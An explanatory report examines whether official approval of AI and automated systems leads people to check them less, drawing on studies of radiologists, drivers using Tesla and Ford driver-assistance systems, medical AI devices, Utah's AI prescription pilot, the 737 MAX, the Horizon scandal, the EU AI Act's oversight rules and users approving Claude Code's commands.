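We can use cases from medical software to check whether results from flight simulations hold for professionals. Wong and colleagues reviewed 30 years of research and warn that relying too much on computer-aided detection can make radiologists read images less well. They also mention the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software failures caused severe harm when operators relied on it too heavily.

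*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience judged the images far less accurately when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced were affected least.

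The experiment predates the current generation of AI, but it used no real AI, so it mainly concerns how radiologists treat advice. A better model would give fewer wrong suggestions, but radiologists wouldn't necessarily be more likely to reject the ones that remain.

Language models pose a further difficulty because they can produce fluent arguments for a wrong diagnosis. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave doctors written cases with advice from a language model, and inserted errors into some of the advice for one group. That group's diagnostic reasoning was clearly worse than that of the group given error-free advice, even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI.

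The trial doesn't show how far faulty advice lowered these doctors' scores below their usual level, because the comparison group received correct advice instead of working without AI. Suppose doctors would score 75 out of 100 alone, 85 with correct advice and 70 with faulty advice. The two groups would differ by 15 points, but faulty advice would have lowered scores by only 5 points from the doctors' usual level. The other 10 points would be the benefit of correct advice, which the group with faulty advice didn't get. Adding a group that worked without AI would separate these effects.

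Doctors can also fail to benefit from a better model. As de Jong reports, Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model outperformed them. The two trials differ in their tasks and in how doctors used the AI, but neither gives much reason to think that doctors can reliably tell good advice from bad. If they can't, a certificate may lead them to accept more bad advice along with the good.

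People may not realise how poorly they judge an AI's answers. De Jong cites research by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which language models improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their own accuracy. Most participants relied on a single prompt. A doctor who overestimates her accuracy has less reason to recheck the AI's answers, even if she doesn't think she trusts the AI.

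### Can people lose the ability to check?

A person might check every case and still miss errors because she has lost the skill to recognise them. Patton and colleagues describe *deskilling* as either forgetting or never learning how to do a task that automation supports. The CAA report concluded that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills.

Deskilling also makes checking less worthwhile. In the earlier example, a nurse who would catch 80% of errors should check whenever she thinks the tool is wrong more than 0.75% of the time. If her skills fade until she would catch only 30%, the threshold rises to

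3 / (0.3 × 500) = 2%.

She then has a good reason to check less, and the lost practice may weaken her skills further. This can happen even if her trust in the tool never changes.

The best-known evidence from AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after several centres in Poland introduced AI that points out possible growths on the screen. When working without AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients after they had begun using it routinely than before.

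This result is consistent with deskilling, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Critics pointed out that the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. A few months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they had practised for years.

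The patients may have changed too. Suppose half of a centre's patients are at high risk and half at low risk, and doctors find adenomas in 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. The overall rate is 30%. If the share of high-risk patients falls to a quarter, the rate becomes

(0.25 × 40%) + (0.75 × 20%) = 25%,

although the doctors are exactly as good as before. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as age and sex, but not for those they haven't.

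Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They could have grown used to waiting for a marker on the screen and searched less actively when none appeared. If so, their performance might recover after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to start using AI and others to wait, then regularly test both groups without AI.

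People don't inevitably lose skills when they use automation. Patton and colleagues point out that automation reduces workload, which could free people to learn how a task works and leave them better at it when the automation is gone. De Jong describes research by Riedl and Bogert that followed chess players who received feedback from AI. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with it.

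As de Jong notes, most studies are too short to test for skill loss. The risk may be greatest for people who are still learning. An experienced nurse who relies on a triage tool spent years judging patients herself before she had it. A nurse who has used the tool since her first day may never have had that practice, so she could perform well with it for years before it failed and people found out she couldn't do the job alone.

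## What happened where officially approved systems were used?

Regulators approved many cars, medical devices and aircraft years ago, and investigators have recorded what drivers, doctors and pilots then did. These records cover a longer period than experiments that last an afternoon. For each case, it matters whether the approval affected people's behaviour by making them trust the system or in some other way.

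| Route | What the approval does | What to expect if this is the main route |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Persuades users that the system is good | People check an approved system less than the same system without approval |
| Permission | Makes it legal to use the system | Use begins when the law allows it, even among people who have doubts |
| Payment | Lets users charge for using the system | Use rises when payment begins, which may be years after approval |
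| Protection from blame | Gives users a defence if something goes wrong | People follow the system most closely where they fear being sued or dismissed |

### Drivers who stopped watching without any approval

American cars with partial automation are a useful comparison because no authority approves these systems before sale. In this kind of automation, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Actual approval can't explain how these drivers behave, though some may wrongly assume that the government has approved the system.

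In a 2020 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, lent volunteers a Volvo with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist for a month. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

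The researchers later repeated the analysis with three more groups, of ten, ten and nine drivers. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compared the first two weeks with the second two and found that the patterns differed between groups. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, one group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. Those drivers stopped paying attention almost at once, so their attention could not decline much further.

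With so few drivers, one or two unusual people can change a group's result. Drivers also decide when to turn the system on. If they save it for quiet motorways, where they would be more distracted anyway, a comparison with manual driving makes the system look worse than it is.

Approval can't explain the differences between brands either. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) asked owners whether they felt comfortable not watching the road while the car drove. The share who said yes was 53% for Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, although all three were on sale under the same rules.

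The design of the systems may explain part of the gap. Some switch off when the driver steers, while others stay on and let the driver adjust the car's position. In a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose systems stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous (IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*). Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers are reluctant to intervene if they have to turn the system back on each time. In that case, they would be keeping their hands off the wheel to save effort rather than because they trust the system.

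### What investigators found after crashes

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives details of 109 such crashes for which investigators could work out when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of these, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, long enough for a car at 110 km/h to travel about 150 metres.

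Investigators could identify how drivers reacted in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These figures show that inattentive drivers crashed, but not how many drivers were inattentive. Suppose 1,000 drivers using Autopilot approach a stopped lorry. Of the 950 who are watching, 5 crash, and of the 50 who aren't, 25 crash. Inattentive drivers then account for 25 of the 30 crashes (83%), but only 5% of all the drivers.

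NHTSA blamed a mismatch between a system that did a lot of the driving and weak checks on the driver's attention. It added that the name "Autopilot" may lead people to overestimate the technology and trust it too much. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for an update that strengthened the warnings, and nearly 99% had received it by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). By then, NHTSA had opened another inquiry into whether the update was good enough.

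The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, reached a similar conclusion about Ford. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, and neither braked before hitting a stationary car at motorway speed. One driver was looking at the car's central screen. The other was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using her phone.

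BlueCruise has a camera that tracks the driver's gaze, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. A driver could look away again and again without getting a warning.

The NTSB's account of how drivers come to rely on such systems closely matches the second half of the four-step claim. With continued use, a driver learns that the car can handle some situations, such as a straight road with little traffic, and stops supervising it there. Eventually, the car meets something it can't handle. The investigators don't think better knowledge of the system would have helped these two drivers, since both were familiar with what it could do.

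So trust can grow and attention can fade without an official approval to start the process. Experience, marketing and design are enough.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

In Europe, where these systems need prior approval, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved a more advanced Tesla system, then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on 10 April 2026. It can steer on city streets as well as motorways, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep watching the road.

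The RDW told drivers that the system was "not self-driving" and that they remained responsible. It also said that the system, used correctly, contributes to road safety and is safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver so strictly. A driver could take these safety claims as a reason to relax, despite the warning that gave them reason to watch the road. By June, the RDW had softened the comparison to "at least as safe" in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

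Use grew quickly. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* reports that on 1 September Tesla claimed more than 70,000 customers in the European countries that had approved it. This growth is what one would expect from permission alone, because these customers couldn't legally use the system before the approval. People who had wanted it for years after watching American videos would have started at the same time as people the RDW had persuaded.

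The RDW reported no "relevant incidents" in those 24 million kilometres. This is too short a distance to say much about deaths. If ordinary drivers have one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, we would expect 0.12 fatal crashes over 24 million. The chance of seeing none is

e^(−0.12) ≈ 89%.

If the system tripled the risk, the chance of seeing none would still be about 70%. It is also too early to tell whether drivers are becoming less attentive, because the average car had driven only about 600 kilometres with the system.

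In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, asked the RDW how it had assessed the risk of overreliance after days, weeks and months of use. This question matters most for the four-step claim. The RDW describes more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing, but trained testers on a schedule may behave very differently from a commuter in her sixth month of using the system.

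Tesla's own statistics have similar limits. In *Article 39*, a page of evidence for the European application, Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose where and when to use the system, which can distort comparisons with manual driving. After Reuters reported that the company had given European regulators misleading safety figures, the Dutch transport minister said that the approval rested on the RDW's independently verified testing, according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*.

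A recent name change could help separate the effect of trust from that of legal permission. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after objections from Germany's transport ministry. The system remained legal in the same countries, so permission couldn't explain any increase in drivers' attention afterwards. The car's camera already records when drivers look away, so their attention before and after could be compared. However, Tesla also agreed to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car, and slower driving could change the number of warnings too.

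Several European countries have approved BlueCruise for motorways (ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*). Researchers could also compare the attention of drivers in those countries with that of Americans, who use it without official approval. They would have to allow for differences in roads, software and rules on driver monitoring.

By late November 2026, eleven more EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Together with the Netherlands, they have 28.6% of the EU's population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). A committee of member states may vote on 15 December on extending the approval to the whole EU, which would need the support of at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the population. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt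 Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). Drivers would then have to stop using the system, even if they trusted it.

### Breast screening and the power of payment

In the 1990s, engineers developed computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on breast X-rays. The radiologist reads the image first, then looks at the marks and decides whether to call the patient back. The FDA approved the first such system in 1998.

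Approval alone does not seem to have persuaded radiologists to use computer-aided detection (CAD). It spread mainly after Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for it in the early 2000s. By 2008, radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

Clinics can have a financial reason to use computer-aided detection (CAD) even if they don't trust it. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 mammograms a year and receives $10 extra for each one it runs through CAD. It brings in an extra $100,000 a year even if its radiologists ignore every mark the software makes. In practice, many radiologists did ignore most marks, because the software flagged so many harmless spots.

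The approval still mattered to insurers, who were unlikely to pay for an unapproved device. It may also have offered radiologists some protection from blame, because one who missed a tumour might have found it harder to explain in court why she hadn't used an approved aid.

In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published the largest comparison of digital mammograms read with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). It covered about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

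The researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their odds of detecting a cancer with CAD were 0.53 times their odds without it. At that ratio, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided would find about 78% with the software. Complacency could explain this, if radiologists searched less carefully where the software had left no mark. But the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.29 to 0.97, and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD. The study also didn't measure trust.

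Modern AI did much better in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist instead of the usual two read most of those rated low-risk. In results published in 2025, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Human checking fell because the trial's designers had planned it, and patients appear to have benefited.

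### Devices that decide without a clinician

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. In the 900-patient trial that supported the authorisation, it correctly identified 87% of patients with the eye disease it screens for and 91% of those without it.

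A clinic using IDx-DR hands over the whole decision from the first use, so no specialist starts out checking each result and later stops. A study of the device would therefore find complete delegation, which the approval permitted, but not the third or fourth step of the claim.

Permission didn't lead to rapid adoption either. A separate billing code for this kind of test came into use in 2021. Wu and colleagues examined American insurance claims in 2023 and found only about 15,000 under that code, in a country with more than 30 million people with diabetes. Clinics may have distrusted the device, but they also had to buy a camera, train staff and find time for the test. Still, the low number is some evidence that official approval isn't enough to make people hand over a decision.

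Liability also affects whether a clinic will use such a device. The maker of IDx-DR said it would accept liability for the device's mistakes, because a family doctor who can't interpret the photographs can hardly be held responsible for the diagnosis. A doctor might agree to use the device on those terms without judging its accuracy.

### Utah's plan to reduce human review

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can't issue new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs.

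Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) explains that the legal basis is a "mitigation agreement", in which a state office waives certain rules that a company would otherwise break. The state says it doesn't endorse any particular product, so the agreement is formally only a permission. But in the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement of the partnership, a senator who sponsored the underlying law spoke of "building trust in the process".

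The pilot reduces human review in stages. According to Healthesystems, a company that manages prescriptions for injured workers, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review the AI's decisions only afterwards. This moves the pilot from level 5 to level 7 on the scale of automation described earlier. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%.

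The difference between 250 patients and 250 renewals per class is important. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake once in 200 renewals. The chance that physicians see none in the first 250 is

0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 29%.

If the pilot covered 20 drug classes, with 250 reviews in each, physicians would see 5,000 renewals and almost certainly come across some of these mistakes.

Humans are so far still reviewing requests in Utah's AI prescription refill pilot. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described its first five months. In those months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed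 with 91% of those recommendations.

At those rates, the AI would recommend renewing 720 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of these. Without prior review in the next phase, those 65 prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them. Many might be harmless. The state says the company rated the disagreements it reported as carrying anywhere from no risk to a minor-to-moderate risk. But the reviewing physicians also worked for the company, Doctronic, and some of their agreement with the AI could come from automation bias. The state has begun an independent review.

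If the pilot continues as planned, it will match most of the four-step claim. An official body will have approved an AI system, the system will have gained authority step by step, and people will be checking less of its work. But the agreement set this schedule from the start, so physicians will stop reviewing renewals before they are issued at the same point whether or not they trust the AI.

Distrust among doctors didn't prevent the pilot either. Utah's medical board wrote to the state with concerns that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed to the full physician review in the first phase, which answers the concern only during that phase.

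Trust may still have influenced the officials who set the schedule, and it may affect whether they let the pilot move past the first phase. Good results in that phase would give them a reason to trust Doctronic, but they would be trusting its record, and the approval would result from that trust.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, though not an AI system, shows what can happen when certifiers rely on someone else's checks. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on two flights that crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

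Pilot complacency can't explain this failure. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, with the agreement of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before the first crash, most pilots didn't know that the software existed, so they can't have relaxed their checks on it out of trust.

The gradual handover happened inside the certification process. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing (32%), and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

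During those years, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at lower speeds and move the tail further. A review panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about how MCAS worked. Trust in Boeing is one likely reason the FAA delegated, but the FAA also had limited staff, Congress had encouraged it to delegate, and Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model.

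Other countries then relied on the FAA's certificate. Aviation authorities have agreements to accept much of each other's work, so they examine only selected parts of a foreign aircraft. This avoids much duplicated work but removes a second chance to find a defect. Suppose each of two regulators has a 70% chance of noticing a flaw. If they examine the aircraft independently, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the second accepts the first one's findings without looking, the flaw gets through 30% of the time.

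This is the clearest example among these cases of an official certificate leading people to check less, although they were regulators rather than users. Even here, trust and legal permission are hard to separate, because the agreements specified which checks regulators could leave out.

The reliance was also reversible. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and European authorities followed a day later, while the FAA waited until 13 March. The European regulator then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

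European regulators are now beginning to rely on an earlier approval of Tesla's system in a similar way, but not all of them accept it without checks of their own. Finland's transport agency used the Dutch approval as a starting point and also assessed the system's safety in Finnish conditions (Traficom, 2026).

### Horizon, a system that courts trusted without a certificate

The British Post Office scandal shows how far people can defer to software that nobody has certified. From 1999, the Post Office installed accounting software called Horizon in its branches. Horizon sometimes reported that money was missing when it wasn't. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to make up the shortfall or face prosecution. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon.

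Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then removed the requirement, and courts went back to an older presumption that a machine is working unless there is evidence that it isn't. Defendants now had to raise any doubts themselves, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company behind Horizon, held most of the records that could have shown a fault.

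The presumption can mislead a court even when software is nearly always right. Suppose that in one year, 20 of 10,000 sub-postmasters steal money and the software wrongly reports a shortfall at another 30 branches. The software is right about 99.7% of branches, but of the 50 with a reported shortfall, only 20 (40%) have a thief. The court needs to know the 40% figure, but general confidence in the computer can lead it to assume something closer to 99.7%.

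Many sub-postmasters didn't trust Horizon. They reported faults and called the helpline, but paid shortfalls out of their savings because their contracts and the threat of prosecution left them little choice. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in the software could have caused such shortfalls, and the Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in large numbers in 2021.

Here the law had much of the effect people fear certificates might have. It made the computer's output authoritative and hard to challenge. It also gave managers a defence, since the courts sided with those who followed the computer. Abolishing every AI certificate wouldn't remove this kind of deference.

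### What can cases like these establish?

American drivers stopped watching the road even though their cars had no official approval, so people can become complacent without it. Clinics were slow to use an approved eye test, which shows that approval isn't always enough to make people hand over decisions. Single cases like these can disprove a general rule, but they can't show how often trust in an approval makes people careless.

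It is hard to tell how often people rely too heavily on approved systems, partly because investigators mostly study failures. The RDW alone issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and their parts, and hardly any lead to an inquiry. The same few disasters might reach the newspapers whether people relied too heavily on one approved product in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Successful uses are also harder to interpret, because a driver who stops watching the road and is lucky leaves no crash to investigate.

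Another limitation is that nobody can observe how the same people would have behaved without the approval. A car's camera can record a Dutch driver taking her eyes off the road, but it can't show whether the RDW's statements, Tesla's marketing or six months without trouble made her comfortable doing so.

With better records, researchers could at least measure how often drivers come to check the system less. The RDW now requires safety reports on Tesla's system every month instead of every year. If these reports included how often each driver received a warning in each month of use, researchers could follow the same drivers over time. They could also randomly choose which new users see the RDW's safety statements in the car's welcome message, much like the voluntary seal test suggested earlier.

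## Do human oversight rules keep people in charge?

Lawmakers usually respond to the risk of complacency by requiring human oversight, which only helps if the overseer keeps checking. A certificate can undermine that checking. For example, an examiner may approve a triage tool on the assumption that nurses will catch its mistakes, and the approval may then give the nurses a reason to stop looking for them.

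### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from December 2027 at the earliest, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the maker of a triage tool would have to enable the nurse to:

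- understand what the tool can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that she may rely on it too much (the Act calls this automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output in any particular case
- stop it safely, for example with a "stop" button.

The maker can build these measures into the product or tell the hospital what to put in place. The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers who consider this disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%, but they catch only 60% if the second person signs whatever the first has approved.

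Article 14 treats human oversight as especially important for risks that remain after the maker has met the other requirements, so the nurse is the last safeguard. If nurses relax because the tool is certified, and catch only 30% of its errors instead of the 80% its maker assumed, three and a half times as many errors will get through as the maker expected.

An examiner who assesses an AI tool before it is sold can check that it has an override button, but not how often nurses at a particular hospital will press it two years later.

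### Who has to keep the overseer alert?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They argue that its division of duties doesn't match the causes of that bias. Only the maker's duties mention it, but the maker doesn't control all the causes. When a nurse uses an AI system, for example, the maker controls the screen and the instructions, while the hospital controls the nurse's workload, training and working conditions.

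A separate article requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly includes a duty to make the nurse aware of automation bias, but the article contains no explicit duty to do so.

They also see a considerable risk that makers will simply add a notice about automation bias to the manual. They think this wouldn't be enough, because the Act requires effective oversight and a notice may change nothing.

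The stricter reading would be difficult to enforce. A nurse who accepts one wrong category may have been careless, or the case may have been hard. An expert could look for patterns in the records, such as 300 approvals in a row that took two seconds each, but would still need to know which decisions were wrong.

People sometimes disagree about whether an AI system's output is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose maker promises that it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised minimum. A recruiter might still accept the list because she considers it fair, and discrimination law doesn't depend on the maker's threshold. Her acceptance alone therefore doesn't show whether she relied too much on the tool.

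Makers could also overcorrect by designing tools that encourage people to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may allow such errors to keep people in control, but the errors still harm the patient or job applicant.

### Can oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Green (2021) makes a more fundamental criticism in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight.

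| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automation | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms when they shouldn't |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely |

Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what human oversight policies require. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often overriding an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates.

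His second argument is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. Two American state supreme courts allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because judges could still decide how much weight to give them. The company behind COMPAS, one of the scoring tools, acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and said staff should override it where appropriate. If staff can't recognise the mistakes, the option to override the tool protects the company more than the defendant.

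Oversight rules can do this kind of harm even when the overseer catches some errors. In the earlier example, 1% of patients end up in the wrong category if nurses catch 80% of the tool's errors, but 3.5% do if nurses catch only 30%. Suppose nurses working without the tool put 3% of patients in the wrong category. A regulator who expects nurses to catch 80% of the tool's errors approves it, but if they catch only 30%, the share of patients in the wrong category rises from 3% to 3.5%.

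Human oversight sometimes works. Green cites a study in which staff at a Pennsylvania child welfare agency overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Once a hospital has decided to use a tool, weak oversight is usually better than none. Green's argument is strongest where the promise of oversight is the reason for approving the tool.

Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. In a 2023 article, Laux also proposed an institutional solution, which is to assume that overseers are fallible and write checks on them into the rules. He and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the AI Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias.

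These proposals shift the work from the nurse to an institution, but the institution's approval is also a kind of certificate. A nurse who hears that a public body has examined both the tool and the oversight has even more reason to check less carefully. Green's review takes place before adoption, so it would need to continue afterwards to detect this effect.

### Do professionals stop a biased AI?

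*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had already done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

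About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants how their AI worked and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the biased AI as much as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they favoured men.

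Yet participants didn't always follow either AI's advice. They chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time when it rated that applicant two points higher than the other, although most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

An AI that people mostly ignore can still change the overall result. Suppose a recruiter working alone would choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of one man and one woman, while an AI recommends the woman in only 20. If the recruiter follows the AI in one pair out of five, chosen at random, she selects the woman in about

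(0.8 × 52) + (0.2 × 20) ≈ 46 pairs.

She has rejected most of the AI's influence, but her slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men.

The experiment leaves open whether overseers can prevent discrimination when that is their job. These professionals earned money for choosing applicants who performed well, not for being fair, and the biased AI predicted performance better than the fair one. Real recruiters may face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops, the 13 participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override the AI and whether their decisions had turned out well.

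*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the centre's EU Policy Lab, reaches a conclusion close to Green's. It recommends using an integrated system that monitors results and shows overseers how well they are doing, rather than relying on individuals.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that repeated permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

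Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August, reports that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier figure from 2026, reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose one of 1,000 requests is dangerous. A careful user who rejects it and 29 harmless requests she doesn't want approves 97%, as does a careless user who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves the dangerous one.

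To tell these users apart, someone has to test them with commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this, according to the software blog Hyrax. People blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic filter blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but, as with the growth of auto-approval, the heaviest users may have been different from the start. Even the early figure of 17% is low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Some users may not have recognised a dangerous command even if they had looked at it for longer.

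Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, though they may instead disagree more often about what to build than about a single command.

Anthropic's solution was to have people approve fewer actions. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting in which Claude makes the permission decisions and safeguards check its actions before they run. In August, Anthropic made this setting the default for most individual and team plans, so new users on those plans start out being asked for fewer approvals, whether or not they trust Claude.

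Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted work, reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although these customers may already have been more productive. Still, if the test results are right, the filter protects users better than their own approvals did. It would stop about 890 of 1,000 dangerous commands. A person who then reviewed the other 110 and still caught 13.6% would stop only 15 more. She would stop more if she could spot the kinds of danger the filter misses.

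A triage tool could have a similar filter, but Article 14 would still require its maker to let people oversee it. That requirement makes sense if nurses notice things that software can't detect, such as a patient turning grey. If the nurses only reread what is on the screen, the law may keep a person in the process without making patients much safer.

### When does oversight last?

The table lists conditions that affect whether people keep checking.

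| Condition | Oversight tends to fade when | Oversight is more likely to last when |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Other tasks compete for attention | The reviewer has time set aside for checking |
| Volume | She approves hundreds of similar items | She reviews fewer, more important decisions |
| Error rate | She almost never sees an error | She meets errors regularly, including planted ones |
| Information | She sees only the AI's answer | She can examine the case herself |
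| Authority | She takes the blame but can't change much | She can override the system without a penalty |
| Feedback | She never learns what happened | She soon learns whether she was right |

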